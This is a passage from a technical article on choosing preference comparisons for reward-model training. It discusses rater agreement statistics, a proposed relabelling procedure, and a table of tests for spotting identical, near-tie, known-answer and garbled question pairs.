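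Retraining can show only how useful the comparisons are as a group. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* instead estimates how much each pair influences performance on validation data. These estimates could help to rank suspect comparisons, but if the validation data come from the selected arm, they will share its faults.

### Hard but useful, or unanswerable

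A comparison that the model never learns may be a good question that needs more data or one that nobody can answer, and the model's own repeated judgements cannot show which. *RightDiff* (2026) selects training pairs that its reward model judges correctly in two to six out of eight attempts, on the reasonable view that these are neither too easy nor too hard. But a pair with a random label would still pass 93% of the time if the model guessed on every attempt, so the method depends on the labels already being trustworthy.

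Asking several raters to answer the same comparison can provide the missing evidence. If five raters choose at random, at least four will agree 37.5% of the time. With nine raters, at least eight will agree on only 4% of comparisons answered at random, but on 93% of comparisons that raters get right 95% of the time. Because each comparison needs nine answers, a team can check only a sample of the suspect ones this way.

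What to do next depends on the answers:

- If raters agree, the question is answerable and the fault lies with the model, which may need better features or more examples of the same kind.
- If raters are split but experts agree, the question is useful and belongs with the experts.
- If both groups are split and each person gives the same answer again later, the comparison is contested.
- If people mostly answer "equal", or change their minds, it is probably a near-tie.
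- If experts also answer "cannot tell", it is unanswerable and should leave the pool.

Swayamdipta and colleagues' relabelling is a precedent for the expert check, although their experts were the researchers themselves. The full procedure is a proposal. Agreement can also mislead, because raters who share a habit will agree about a question that none of them can judge. Asking them to explain a few of their choices may reveal this.

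### Testing for A to E

The table shows whether each test would reveal an objective that favours one of the four poor questions in the running example. Question B, the good one, should pass every test.

| Test | A: identical | C: known answer | D: near-tie | E: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Score plotted against gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading selected pairs | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
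| "Equal" and "cannot tell" | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Swapped repeats | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if raters guess at random |
| Agreement between raters | Only if they must choose | No | Yes | Yes, if raters guess at random |
| Fall in disagreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training map | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The tests that fail on E use only the reward models' predictions, as AERO's entropy filter does. The tests that succeed also use information the models don't have, which comes from a developer who knows that a planted pair is gibberish, a reader who can see that it is, or a rater who can say so. A training map falls in between because it uses the raters' answers but doesn't distinguish a wrong guess from a hard question.

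If raters always pick the longer of two pieces of gibberish, their answers will be consistent even though the comparison is meaningless. Only three checks can then detect the problem: planting bad pairs in the pool to see whether the objective selects them, reading the pairs it selects, and giving raters a "cannot tell" button. The first two need no raters, so a team can run them before spending any of its labelling budget.
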